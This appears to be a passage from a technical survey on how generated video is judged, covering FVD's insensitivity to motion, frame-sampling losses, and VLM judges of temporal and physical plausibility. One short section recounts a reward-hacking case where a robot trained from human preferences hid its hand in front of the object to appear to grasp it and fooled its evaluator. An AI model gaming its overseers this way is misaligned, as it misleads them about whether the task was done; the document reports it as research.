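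A detector can recognise generated video without finding a defect in it. In *VidGuard-R1*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to recognise generated video, and it scored over 96% on two existing benchmarks, partly by using cues such as length. In one benchmark, the real videos often ran for more than 10 seconds and the generated ones usually for less than 4. On a new set with matched resolution, frame rate and other properties, accuracy was about 86%.

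People use misleading cues too. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers were right 60% of the time and often mistook real clips of natural environments for AI-generated ones. Runway's study of its own Gen-4.5 model reports 57.1% accuracy overall and only 45 to 47% on animals and architecture. Runway has an interest in the result, but it is similar to the others. All of these studies tested whether viewers could tell where a clip came from, not whether they could tell what was wrong with it. A viewer can notice an odd shadow and still think the clip is real. The studies therefore don't measure how often people miss defects, but they show that a generated clip can look right to people and still differ measurably from real footage.

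### When the evaluator is the one misled

A judge can also agree with people completely and still reward failure. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a case from the work of Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot was trained to grasp an object using a reward model learned from a person's choices between pairs of clips. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it, and the evaluator approved.

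The reward model had learned the evaluator's preference correctly, so testing it against the evaluator's own choices on these clips would have revealed no errors. A better model would not have helped, because the evaluator could not judge depth from that camera angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The robot's trick would be acceptable in a film, where an actor can pretend to hold something as long as nobody notices. When the audience is human, the goal is perceived quality, and a trace that only a detector can find does the viewer no harm. A judge that penalised such traces would push training toward changes that nobody would see. On this view, we only need to decide which viewers to ask and how closely they should look.

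Robots can learn from generated video, but *Physion-Eval* argues that visual plausibility is not enough when video serves as a simulation, because objects have to persist and forces have to produce the right results. Human approval is only a proxy for this physical accuracy. A viewer will probably notice a ball that vanishes, but not one that rolls 5% too fast. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* therefore scores videos on their physics, using recordings of real experiments for comparison.

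*Training Object Permanence in World Models*, where the videos also serve as simulations, uses human preference as its main measure and similarity to a reference clip as a secondary one. A generator that just reproduces the opening scene can closely match the reference pixel by pixel without ever showing the hidden object reappear, which a person would notice at once. But the reference clips are animated by hand, without a physics engine, so neither measure would reliably catch a small error in speed or force. Only a test with the robot could show how much such an error matters.

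## Temporal coherence

Every frame of a generated video can look fine while the video as a whole looks wrong. A face turns into someone else's, a wall shimmers, or a cup jumps from one hand to the other. These are failures of temporal coherence, the stability of objects, identity and motion from frame to frame. Some judges miss them because the scoring method ignores the order of the frames or drops the frames that show the defect. Others receive the right frames in order but make little use of that order.

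### Losing time by construction

The simplest video metric scores each frame separately and takes the average. For a clip with frames $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an image scorer $f$,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(x_t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f(x_{\pi(t)})$$

for any reordering π, because both sums contain the same terms. If someone shuffles a clip of a woman crossing a room, so that she flashes from one spot to another, the score stays exactly the same. A better image scorer doesn't help, since the equation holds for every $f$. Taking the minimum or the median of the frame scores doesn't help either.

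WBench uses CLIP similarity to compare each frame with the next, which makes the score depend on frame order. But reversing a clip doesn't change the score, because two frames are equally similar in either order, so spilled milk can flow back into its glass without lowering the score. A frozen clip gets the highest possible score, so training on this metric alone would reward a generator for keeping everything still.

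Frame sampling loses time differently. Suppose a judge receives one frame every $s$ seconds and a defect lasts $d$ seconds. If $d$ is at least $s$, some sampled frame must fall inside the defect. If $d$ is shorter, the judge receives a defective frame only when the defect begins less than $d$ seconds before a sampling time. Those starting points make up a fraction $d/s$ of each interval, so if the defect is equally likely to start anywhere,

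$$P(\text{caught}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{s}\right)$$

| Length of defect | 1 frame per second | 2 per second | 8 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame of a 24-per-second clip | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.1 seconds | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 seconds | 50% | 100% | 100% |

"Caught" here means only that a frame showing the defect reaches the judge, which may still miss it. The formula also assumes that a single frame can show the defect. When a cup jumps from one hand to the other, each frame looks normal on its own, and at two sampled frames per second, the person could have switched hands between frames.

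Sampling frames can hide regular flicker completely. If every other frame of a 24-frame-per-second clip is slightly too dark, a judge that samples two frames per second receives a steady clip, because it gets every twelfth frame and these all have the same brightness. At eight frames per second it gets every third frame, and these alternate between normal and dark, so the flicker reappears.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of brief events, allows a rough check of the formula. It marks the start and end of 609 events in 300 videos, such as a ball changing direction or an object falling. The median event lasts 0.54 seconds, so a judge that samples one frame per second should catch an event of that length 54% of the time. Two reviewers checked the frames that five models would receive and found adequate evidence of 42 to 44% of the events. This is probably lower than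 predicted because a frame can fall inside an event without showing it clearly, and because a cap on the number of frames means long videos are sampled less often. At eight frames per second, where the formula predicts that nearly every event is caught, the reviewers found evidence of 90 to 97%.

### The Fréchet video distance

A metric can process every frame in order and still be nearly indifferent to motion. The best-studied case is the Fréchet video distance (FVD), for years one of the most widely used measures of video generators. It compares a fixed video network's outputs, called features, for real and generated clips. It summarises each set by the mean μ of its features and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together:

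$$\text{FVD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated. The first term measures how far apart the two averages are, and the second measures the difference in spread. A lower score is better.

Whether this formula is sensitive to time depends on the features. These usually come from I3D, a network trained to classify human actions in Kinetics-400, a video dataset in which a single frame often gives the action away. For example, "playing saxophone" is the only category with a saxophone, so a network can get the label right by detecting the instrument, without using information about how the musician moves.

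*On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) opens by comparing two sets of warped real videos. One set had the same warp on every frame of a clip, and the other had a slightly milder warp that changed from frame to frame, which made the picture wobble badly. Most people would call the steady set closer to the originals, but it got an FVD of 317.10 and the wobbling set got 310.52, where lower is better.

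That example mixes two changes, since the wobbling frames were also a little less distorted. The main experiment separated them. The researchers applied warping or blur at matched strength, either identically to every frame or with fresh random settings for each, and used the image version of the Fréchet distance to check that the individual frames were equally bad. The two sets differed by at most 1.1% on that check. FVD did rise when the distortion flickered, but how much depended on the dataset:

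| Dataset | Rise in FVD from flicker |
|---|---|
| FaceForensics (faces) | 3.6% |
| Something-Something-v2 (handling objects) | 14.0% |
| Kinetics-400 (human actions) | 15.9% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 16.8% |
| Taichi-HD (tai chi) | 18.2% |
| Sky Time-lapse (clouds) | 35.7% |

FVD penalizes flicker, but only weakly, so a generator could offset the penalty for severe flicker with slightly better frames.

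The study's other main test removed motion altogether. The researchers took 16,384 clips from a generator and froze each one by repeating its first frame 16 times. They then searched for the mixture of frozen clips that would give the lowest FVD and drew 2,048 clips from it. Across ten combinations of generator and dataset, this selection lowered the score of the frozen clips by 32 to 55%, although none of them contained any motion. For the generator DIGAN on time-lapse skies, randomly chosen frozen clips scored 231, while selected frozen clips scored 116, which was better than the 157 scored by the normal moving clips.

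Selection exploits the metric's perceptual null space (changes nobody can see), although the term fits this experiment a little loosely. Freezing the clips holds their motion constant, but the search can still pick better-looking frames. When the researchers ran the same search on moving clips, the ones it picked looked clearly better than the ones it rejected. Some of the drop in FVD may therefore reflect a real gain in appearance, but none of it can reflect a gain in motion, so a falling FVD is poor evidence of better motion.

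FVD also misranked real generators. A variant of StyleGAN-V produced 128-frame clips whose motion collapsed into repeated patterns, yet it scored better than the original, at 173 against 191 (lower is better). With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos, the variant scored 617 and the original 333, which agrees with what people see.

These features helped in the controlled tests too. When warping caused the flicker, the score rose five times as much with one version of VideoMAE-v2 as with I3D. With another version, selecting among frozen clips lowered the score by only 5 to 13%. To find the cause, the researchers compared two networks of the same size trained on the same Kinetics-400 videos, one by filling in hidden parts and the other by predicting action labels. The difference between these two accounted for most of the improvement, which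 suggests that the training task is the main source of the bias. This makes sense because a network can often name an action from one frame but has to follow the motion to fill in missing parts of a video.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, returned to these experiments in October 2026 to find out where the distance comes from. They treat it as the cost of moving the real clips' features until they match the mean and covariance of the generated ones. If $T(x)$ is the place to which the cheapest such plan moves the point $x$, then

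$$\text{FD} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - T(x)\|^2, \qquad \text{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top (x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

The second expression measures only the part of each move along a chosen direction $w$. Summing these parts over a full set of perpendicular directions gives the whole distance, so a researcher can calculate each direction's share.

Lee and Kim rebuilt the two distorted sets from 2,048 real clips. The "appearance" directions are those in which a steady distortion moves the features, and the "flicker" directions are those in which the features move further when the distortion flickers. The table gives the share of the distance from real video that lies along the top ten directions of each kind, with blur as the distortion.

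| Clips compared with real video | Features | Appearance share | Flicker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickering test clips | I3D | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Flickering test clips | VideoMAE-v2 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Clips from the generator ModelScope | I3D | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Clips from the generator ModelScope | VideoMAE-v2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With I3D features, the blur itself accounts for most of the difference between the flickering clips and real video, while with VideoMAE-v2 the flicker does. The two kinds of direction overlap, so the shares in a row can't be added together. The result for ModelScope is weaker. Both shares are small, which suggests that most of that generator's distance has some other cause, and when Lee and Kim used warping instead of blur, appearance outweighed flicker even with VideoMAE-v2.

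The strength of the distortion also affects the older measurements. With I3D and blur, flicker multiplied FVD by 1.41 at the mildest setting but by only 1.07 at the harshest, because damage to the frames dominates the score. The 2024 percentages are averages over five strengths and would have been higher with only mild distortions, which are closer to the output of a good generator.

### Shuffled frames

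VLMs receive video frames in sequence, so they could in principle use the order. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by shuffling the frames and asking the same questions again. It used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models on popular tests of video understanding. Scores hardly changed. After shuffling, GPT-4o scored slightly higher on one benchmark and Gemini 1.5 Pro on another.

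Much of this result reflects the questions, since some, such as reading the speed on a dashboard, don't depend on the order of the frames. Feng and colleagues called a question temporal if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro answered it correctly with the frames in order and incorrectly after a shuffle. Only 9 to 23% of questions qualified, depending on the benchmark, and some of those probably qualified by luck, since a model that guesses will sometimes switch from right to wrong. The models may have been able to use frame order but rarely needed it to answer.

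A high overall score on a video benchmark such as EgoSchema is weak evidence that a judge follows motion. Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B on EgoSchema overall, 65.8% to 61.8%, but lost on the temporal questions, 37.8% to 46.7%. There were only 45 of those, so the gap was four questions. But LLaVA-Video-7B also led on the 371 temporal questions in VideoMME, 42.6% to 36.7%.

*Moment-Video*, first released in June 2026, avoids the problem by asking only questions whose answers depend on a brief event. Its annotators chose the event first, then wrote the question, and threw out any question that a viewer could answer without seeing the event. Liu and colleagues shuffled the frames for all 1,000 questions. In a separate test on 300 questions, they kept the order but removed the frames showing the event.

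| Model, 2026 | In order | Shuffled | In order (300 questions) | Event removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.3% | 19.4% | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.4% | 19.2% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 17.8% | 15.4% | 20.7% | 13.0% |

All three models lose accuracy when the frames are shuffled, so they do use frame order. As expected, the loss is on questions that depend on order. Shuffling cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on counting repeated actions from 21.4% to 11.0%, while each model got one or two more right out of 135 questions about whether something happened at all. Removing the event lowered accuracy more than shuffling did, as expected if the models based their answers on the event.

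The models are still wrong most of the time. The best of the 34 in the main test, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, while people scored 84.3% on a sample of 200 questions. A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the same option under every ordering of the choices, but most questions are open-ended, so this strict rule doesn't apply to them.

Missing frames explain only part of the gap. The reviewers checked 300 questions against the frames that each of four open-weight models received at eight frames per second. For each model, they judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of the questions, but accuracy on those questions was only 21 to 32%. For 43 questions, Liu and colleagues could supply every frame of the original video. Qwen3.6-27B answered 9 of these correctly, Gemma-4-31B 13 and InternVL3.5-30B-A3B 5.

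These are direct questions about visible events, which are needed to show a perceptual gap. A model that can't report a half-second event when asked about it is unlikely to mark down a half-second defect that nobody mentions. The benchmark includes 79 AI-generated clips with artifacts, the material closest to a judge's work. Seed-2.0-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each answered 45.6% of the questions about these clips correctly, and the average across all models was 11.9%. People answered only 66.7% correctly, though the sample was small. None of these models was among the strongest available by December 2026, so the figures describe judges that developers were using earlier that year and may no longer describe the best ones.

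### Judging motion

Answering questions is a different task from judging, which *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested directly. It used clips of about five seconds from eight generators, the newest from December 2024. Each comparison of two clips covered one of 15 aspects and was given one of four labels: the first clip was better, the second was better, both were equally good, or both were equally bad. The judges chose from the same four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

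| Aspect | InternVL-2.5-78B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of motion | 33.8% | 38.5% | 78.7% |
| Consistent appearance over time | 47.8% | 41.7% | 90.0% |
| Flicker | 70.9% | 60.6% | 92.0% |
| Aesthetic quality | 71.4% | 64.3% | 91.3% |
| Appearance matches the prompt | 76.6% | 66.2% | 92.0% |
| Average of all 15 aspects | 53.7% | 54.6% | 88.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average of the 11 models but was still 33 points behind people. It was 40 points behind on naturalness of motion, where InternVL-2.5-78B did little better than guessing.

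Several features of the test widen the gap. The annotators kept only pairs they felt confident about, which raises the human figure. The four-way choice also penalises calibration errors, where a judge sees no difference between two clips but sets the threshold for "good" too high or too low. The judges received 12 frames per clip, about one every 0.4 seconds, so a 0.1-second glitch had roughly a 24% chance of appearing in those frames.

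Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judges handled some aspects of motion well. When Wang and colleagues had models rate one clip at a time from 16 frames, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 92.6 for judging how much the subject moved and 48.9 for judging whether the movement was natural. Random ratings would score about 50 and 48, respectively. The frames evidently contained enough information to judge the amount of movement, but the model could not judge its naturalness from them.

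Wang and colleagues suspect that video encoding matters. Most VLMs encode each frame separately and rely on the language model to connect them. Two small models with encoders built for video, Video-LLaVA and VideoChat2-Mistral, scored 55.5 and 52.8 on naturalness, ahead of Qwen2-VL-72B, even though Video-LLaVA received only eight frames. The advantage is modest, and InternVL-2.5-78B beat both with 61.8, so an encoder built for video is at most part of the answer.

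Errors of this kind can affect leaderboard rankings. Qwen2-VL-72B rated HunyuanVideo above Movie Gen Video for temporal quality, by 77.1 to 74.7, but human annotators preferred Movie Gen Video. They rated it at least as good as the other model in 96.6% of its comparisons, against 86.6% for HunyuanVideo. The judge and the annotators both placed these two models well above two older generators, so the judge's ranking was wrong only for the closely matched pair.

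### Evidence that the sampling rate hardly matters

If brief defects were common and judges penalised them, scores should fall as a judge receives more frames. *KeyFrame-Compass* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such effect. The benchmark gives generators a series of reference images, and they have to produce a video that passes through them in order. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rates flicker, stutter, consistency and other qualities from eight frames per second. Tang and colleagues repeated the evaluation at four and two frames per second with the same videos and prompts. They write that the scores "vary only slightly", but give no figures.

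The result is encouraging for ranking generators. Sampling two frames per second uses a quarter as much input as sampling eight, and the sampling formula predicts no loss for defects that last half a second or more. A character whose face changes between shots, or a scene that degrades into a blur, will show up at either rate. The benchmark's scores also seem to track expert judgment. On pairs of videos where most human experts preferred the same one, the automatic scores agreed with them 81% of the time for video quality and 78% for coherence over time and space. Tracking and image-matching software supplies part of the coherence score and accounts for some of that agreement. The five generators compared also ranged widely in quality, which makes agreement easier.

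A slight difference in average score between frame rates is weak evidence that the judge catches brief defects, because averaging can hide them. Suppose one clip in ten has a 0.1-second glitch, and the judge lowers a clip's score by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it receives a frame showing the glitch. At two frames per second, it catches 20% of the glitches, and the average score drops by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. At eight, it catches 80%, and the average drops by 0.016. The difference of 0.012 is slight by most standards. Yet at the lower rate the judge misses four out of five glitches, which matters a good deal when the score is used to select individual clips or train a generator.

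The scores would also stay flat if the judge ignored the extra frames and missed brief defects at every rate. *Moment-Video* tested the same model and gives some evidence against this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26.9% of the questions correctly at one frame per second and 38.3% at five, so it can use additional frames when a question points it towards a brief event. Its accuracy was no higher at eight frames per second (36.3%) or sixteen (36.6%). The benchmark has no result at two frames per second, the lowest rate Tang and colleagues tried, so most of the improvement may already have occurred by that rate. For other models, on short videos where the cap on frames didn't interfere, going from one frame per second to eight raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-30B-A3B's by 2.5.

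To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher could insert a 0.1-second glitch at a random point in each of several clean clips and compare the scores before and after at both sampling rates. If the judge penalises every glitch it receives, the share of clips that lose marks should rise from about 20% at two frames per second to about 80% at eight. If the share barely rises, the judge is missing glitches in frames it already receives, and sending it more frames would waste money.

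## Physical plausibility

In one generated clip, a block of ice sprays water for no visible reason and then grows as it melts. A judge could receive every frame in order and still miss both errors, because no single frame shows either one. To detect the growth, the judge has to compare the block's size early and late in the clip, allow for any camera movement, and apply the fact that melting ice shrinks. To detect that the spray has no cause, it has to search the earlier frames for a possible one.

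When a cup passes behind a robot's arm, the judge has to keep track of it while it is hidden to tell whether the same cup reappears. Contact is also hard to judge because an image is flat. A gripper in front of an apple overlaps it on the screen whether or not the two are touching, so the judge has to work out depth before it can conclude that the apple moved by itself.

The ice clip comes from *Physion-Eval*, whose expert annotators caught both errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead reported a shadow artifact that doesn't exist and gave the wrong timestamp.

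### Untrained viewers and ten judges

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues released a benchmark based on 2,486 real videos. They gave the first frame and a caption of each video to five generators: Kling 2.5, Wan 2.2, Sora 2, Hailuo 2.3 and Veo 3.1 Fast. The third-person videos show processes such as collisions, melting and reflection, and the first-person ones show kitchen work from the cook's point of view. Experts found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the generated third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person ones.

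A separate study compared automated judges with ordinary viewers. Sixteen untrained people watched silent clips of four to eight seconds, half real and half generated, and made more than 12,000 judgements of whether a clip looked physically realistic. Ten VLMs, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, answered much the same question. The study measured performance with Youden's J, the share of real clips passed minus the share of defective clips passed.

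| March 2026 | Third-person clips | First-person clips |
|---|---|---|
| J of untrained viewers, across the five generators | 24.9–37.1% | 48.4–61.8% |
| J of the best VLM judge | 19.1% | 9.8% |
| Defective clips that Gemini 3.0 Pro passed | 74.4% | 90.1% |

People did better on first-person clips, while the best judge did worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generators make more errors in these clips because the camera moves a lot and the generators were trained on little first-person footage. The extra errors evidently helped people but not the judges. A judge with a J of 9.8% is almost useless for comparing generators.

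Before the test, the researchers narrowed 1,500 source videos to the 1,121 whose generated versions had clear glitches. The 74.4% and 90.1% are therefore shares of clips selected for visible errors, not of everything the generators produce. The screening also slightly favours people, because it keeps errors that a person has already spotted and drops any that only software could find.

Even so, viewers scored as low as 24.9% on third-person clips, so they must have accepted many of these clear glitches or rejected many real clips. They more likely accepted glitches, because they were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch. An error that most viewers accept doesn't count as a perceptual gap, so the first-person result is the stronger evidence of one. Viewers were also worse at spotting errors involving light or heat than errors in how objects move or bend, and an untrained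 viewer might well miss the growing ice.

Sending the judges more frames did not help much. Gemini 3.0 Pro's J on third-person clips from Kling 2.5 fell from 13.7% at one frame per second to 10.5% at five and 8.1% at ten. On first-person clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, it went from 3.7% to 5.6% and then 4.1%. GPT-5.2's J stayed between 1.5% and 3.2% whether it received 12, 24 or 48 frames. Longer reasoning changed the J of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about two points at most. Zhang and colleagues did not test the visual encoder, but they suggest that this reasoning takes place mostly in language and so can't recover a detail the encoder has already lost.

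J may even make the judges look better than they are, because it counts a rejection for the wrong reason as a success. In a clip of basketballs in a hydraulic press, the experts objected that, starting at 2.7 seconds, a flattened ball shattered when it should have sprung back. Gemini 3.0 Pro also judged the clip unrealistic, but its explanation described balls turning into flat textures within the first half second. Another of the paper's examples, in which a press comes down on a cucumber, is less convincing. The experts' objection was that the cucumber split into four equal sections, and Gemini's was that it jumped into a "pre-diced state". The paper labels Gemini's account a hallucination, although both accounts seem to describe the same event.

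### Robots and hands

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 judges in October 2026 on 800 generated videos of robot grippers, robot hands and human hands manipulating objects. People rated each video from 1 to 5 on two scales. Physical adherence covers whether the hand, the objects and the scene stay intact and whether contact looks right. Instruction alignment covers whether the video shows the requested task, so a robot that does the wrong task believably can still get full marks for physical adherence. One annotator rated each video, a second reviewed the ratings and an expert settled the final score.

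Most judges received four frames per second, up to 32 frames, and a prompt that listed what to check. The table gives each judge's correlation with the human ratings.

| Judge, October 2026 | Physics | Instruction | Exact match on physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 | 24.5% |
| Seed-2.1-Lite | 0.590 | 0.694 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 0.655 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 | 33.4% |
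| WBench visual-plausibility judge | 0.412 | not tested | 31.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.379 | 0.461 | 22.3% |
| VideoPhy-2 scorer | 0.152 | 0.147 | 29.0% |
| RoboJudge-9B (Qwen3.5-9B after training) | 0.645 | 0.775 | 43.4% |

GPT-5.5 was the best existing judge of whether the video followed the instruction, but only average among the large commercial models on physics. In one clip it missed extra hands and duplicated stickers, though a judge can spot these without any knowledge of forces. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranked the videos most accurately on physics but rarely gave the right score because it scored 65.5% of them too low, which is a calibration error rather than a failure to see.

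Judges trained on other kinds of video did poorly here. The WBench judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with its own annotators' average ratings in May 2026, but only 0.41 on these videos. Part of the drop may come from asking a different question, since the judge was trained to rate visual plausibility in general.

Simple metrics also correlated weakly with the physics ratings. MUSIQ, which rates the technical quality of single frames, reached 0.078, and a measure of how much the pixels change between frames reached 0.155. A metric that uses the image encoder DINO to compare each frame's features with those of the previous frame and the first frame reached 0.392, slightly better than Qwen3.5-9B. This metric involves no physics, but it probably benefits because a hand that melts or an object that vanishes also changes the frame's features.

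As in *Physion-Eval*, sampling more frames barely helped a strong judge. GPT-5.5's correlation on physics was 0.483 at two frames per second, 0.489 at four and 0.483 at eight. Qwen3.5-9B's correlation rose from 0.316 at two frames per second to 0.379 at four, then stopped improving.

### What training added

Ma and colleagues built RoboJudge-9B by training Qwen3.5-9B on 12,351 videos, none of them made from the benchmark's source clips. Three VLMs proposed scores for each video, and human annotators corrected the average and noted their evidence. GPT-5.5 then rewrote the notes as explanations for the model to imitate. After the model had trained on these explanations, the researchers applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 when the judge's score matched the human score exactly and 0 otherwise.

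The correlation across both kinds of rating rose from 0.401 to 0.719. The first stage alone, which took about two hours on four GPUs, raised it to 0.700. On physics, the trained judge leads Gemini 3.7 Flash by 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.078, so the two may be equally good. The trained judge's exact-match rate of 43.4% looks better beside the rate for people. At the end of their own training, two annotators gave the same score only 52.9% of the time, although they were within a point of each other 92.1% of the time.

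Much of the gain disappears on other videos. On *Physion-Eval*, the final judge's J was 9.3%, up from 5.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but the version before GRPO did slightly better, at 10.5%. The final judge had probably learned more about these annotators' scale and these generators' typical errors than about physical errors in general.

The two studies' main figures can't be compared directly because one is J on clips chosen for clear errors and the other is a correlation over videos of every quality. Zhang and colleagues also prompted judges with one general question, while Ma and colleagues listed specific things to check. But in early and mid-2026 models, both found that judges fell well short of people, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of video. Training narrows the gap a lot on videos like those in the training set, but only a little on other videos.

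### Models from autumn 2026

Newer judges do better, though unevenly. *RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026 on 761 generated robot videos and 130 real ones. Each judge received 16 evenly spaced frames and a question about one kind of error. The figures are AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the agreement between two human annotators before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

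| Error | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears, vanishes or duplicates | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.86 |
| Rigid object changes shape | 0.843 | 0.735 | 0.764 | 0.75 |
| Object moves without contact | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.80 |
| Part of the robot bends or stretches | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.757 | 0.68 |
| Solids pass through each other | 0.781 | 0.683 | 0.654 | 0.67 |

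The two strongest judges are good at detecting objects that appear or duplicate, an error that is often visible in many frames. All three judges are worst at detecting when solids pass through each other, which may last only a few frames in a small part of the picture. But people also disagree most about that error, so unreliable labels may explain some of the poor results. Movement without contact is a clearer weakness, because the annotators agreed well on it and the judges still lagged.

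RoboJudge-9B averaged 0.669 on this benchmark, below all three, even though its training data included videos from four of the five generators. The comparison is somewhat unfair because RoboJudge-9B gives each video a single physics score, while the benchmark tests for separate errors.

*PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in October 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The models scored videos from 1 to 5, compared pairs of videos, and answered multiple-choice questions about what the videos showed. Some questions asked for the ratio between two objects' sizes. Others asked which option best explained what was impossible in a clip and what change would make it possible.

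| Model | Rank correlation with human scores | Pairs | Size ratios | Explaining the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 51% | 43% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.61 | 54% | 35% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 38% | 25% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.57 | 57% | 35% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 53% | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.21 | 37% | 30% | 71% |

GPT-6 Sol's scores correlate with human scores far better than GPT-5.2's do, so the March results for GPT-5.2 don't show the limit of current models. The improvement may be a little smaller than it looks. The researchers gave every real video a 5 without asking anyone to rate it, so a model can raise its correlation just by recognising real footage.

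GPT-6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.2 at comparing pairs of videos. The test is hard by design, since the human scores differ by no more than two points in most pairs of generated videos. Other pairs consist of two real videos, and the right answer is that neither is better. The models tended to pick a winner anyway, which is again a problem of judgement rather than sight.

### Missing knowledge or missed events

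A judge could know the relevant physics and detect an error, yet still give an impossible clip a useless score. A judge that didn't know the physics would struggle to explain the error even when asked, and better frames would not help. The last column of the table is evidence against such ignorance for ordinary errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right explanation 76% of the time, yet its scores correlated at only 0.31 with people's. Peng and colleagues found that it tended to give the lowest mark to real and generated videos alike, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B tended to give the highest.

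Peng and colleagues argue that perception can't be the whole problem either. GPT-5.2 ranked third of the 16 models on questions about what is visible but fourteenth on questions that require reasoning about it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the visible features include camera movement and scene layout, which a model could read well while missing a brief contact. Some of the reasoning questions also depend on fine visual detail, such as whether an object will stop just before a mark or exactly on it.

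Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test, changing the frames but keeping the model and the basic prompt the same. In both conditions, the prompt given to Gemini 4 Argon included the rule that two solids can never occupy the same space. In one condition, Gemini received 16 evenly spaced frames. In the other, software rebuilt the objects in 3D and found the moments when one might have passed through the other's surface. Gemini then received close-ups of those moments, with full views filling the rest of the 16 frames.

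The judge's AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.894, closing about half the gap to a perfect score. Knowledge of the rule can't explain the difference, so much of the original failure came from the input the judge received. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better moments from the benefit of enlarging them. The result may also explain why sending more frames did so little in the earlier studies, since extra full-size frames don't make a small event larger. On just 70 videos from a different benchmark with its own labels, the full method had a smaller advantage over Gemini with evenly spaced frames, 0.787 against 0.736.

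The wording of the question also affects how well judges detect implausible videos. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight judges on eight frames from each of 439 generated robot videos. When asked only whether a video was plausible, many did little better than guessing. The researchers then asked about specific errors, such as objects that vanish, float or pass through each other, and told the judges to ignore whether the robot completed its task. On the 320 videos whose prompts matched the first frame, Qwen3-VL-32B's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.75 and InternVL3-14B's rose from 0.51 to 0.71. Eight of the ten judges improved overall, while Gemma-3-12B got slightly worse.

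The list of errors may have taught some judges something new, but probably not Qwen3-VL-32B, which chose the right explanation 71% of the time in Peng and colleagues' test. More likely, the general question let it judge something else, such as how tidy the video looked. Whatever the reason, the eight frames contained enough information for it to do much better. Some of the gap in *Physion-Eval* may come from its general question, and the same judges might have caught more glitches if asked about them by name, though untrained viewers didn't need such help. The scorer in *PhyMetric* (2026) also asks about the particular scene.

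The result also counts against the idea that the encoder loses everything important, as does a finding from *GeoPhys* (2026). Milkey and colleagues report that VLM judges in that paper were near chance at detecting physical violations, while a score computed directly from an image encoder's features did better. The encoder tested may differ from the one inside a given judge, so this finding is suggestive at most.

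Some physical judgements remain difficult even when the judge has the rule and a precise question. In 119 of Milkey and colleagues' videos, the prompt specified a property that the first frame could not show. One prompt said that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. In Wan 2.2's video, the tea poured like water, and people gave the clip the highest mark for plausibility because nothing in the picture was wrong. Of the 47 videos in this group that people found plausible, 34 did not show the stated property.

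The ten judges were given the property and the expected result, then asked whether the video showed it. They averaged 0.57, so being given the expected result hardly helped them recognise it. Adding measurements of motion raised the average to 0.70, which is still modest because a baseline given only the generator of each video reached 0.68.

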